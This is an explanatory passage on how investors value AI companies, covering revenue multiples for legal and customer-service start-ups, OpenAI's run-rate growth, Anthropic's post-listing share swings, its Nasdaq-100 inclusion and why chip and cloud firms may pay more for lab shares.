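Investors pay even higher multiples for some start-ups that sell AI for legal work and customer service. Tunguz's *How does the market value an AI harness?* reports that a June 2025 funding round valued the legal start-up Harvey at $5 billion, or 67 times its revenue of about $75 million. Tunguz calculates a multiple of up to 129 for Decagon, which automates customer service, but the revenue estimate is uncertain. Part of the reason could be that investors expect AI to take over services revenue, since both companies compete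 for money that now pays for people's work. The multiples could also be higher because a company with $75 million of revenue can triple its sales far more easily than one with $80 billion.

Run-rate pricing still depends on investors believing that growth will continue, and the labs have given them reason to. *How quickly are Anthropic and OpenAI growing their revenue?* (You and Bye) reports that OpenAI's run rate tripled in a year to more than $40 billion in August. In *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, Albergotti (2026) doubts that early revenue is a good predictor of which company will win in the long run. If he is right, a revenue multiple could reflect the whole industry's prospects reasonably well but still be a poor guide to Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

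Anthropic's shares gained nearly 50% in six trading sessions up to 3 December, which run rates can't explain. Analysts cited by Sina attribute the wide price swings partly to a shortage of available shares. Only about 1.1 billion of the 13.09 billion outstanding shares were sold in the listing, and investors traded about 2.3 billion in the first ten sessions, so each available share changed hands about twice on average. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, expects more supply when lock-ups, the agreements that stop employees and early investors from selling, expire. If the holders of the other 12 billion shares sold 5% of them, the number available would grow by more than half.

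Index funds have less influence on Anthropic's share price than the headlines suggest. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and funds that copy the index will then have to own its shares regardless of its prospects. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites estimates that they will buy about $6 billion of shares, $4.5 billion through a single fund. At $121.04 a share, that is about 50 million shares, or roughly a fifth of an average day's trading so far. Other traders may buy early to sell to the funds, but most of the recent rise came before Nasdaq's announcement. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) notes that the shares had already risen for six sessions in a row by then.

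Some investors also have a reason to pay more for a lab's shares than they are worth to anyone else. Suppose a chipmaker buys $1 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the money on chips it could not otherwise have afforded. If the chipmaker keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it earns $600 million on the chips, so it breaks even if the shares are worth only $400 million. Seven chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in this year's private placement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also collect fees when they sell Claude, so they have another reason to want Anthropic to grow. But the seven companies supplied only about a fifth of the money Anthropic raised in November, and the other investors paid the same $83 a share without selling it any chips.
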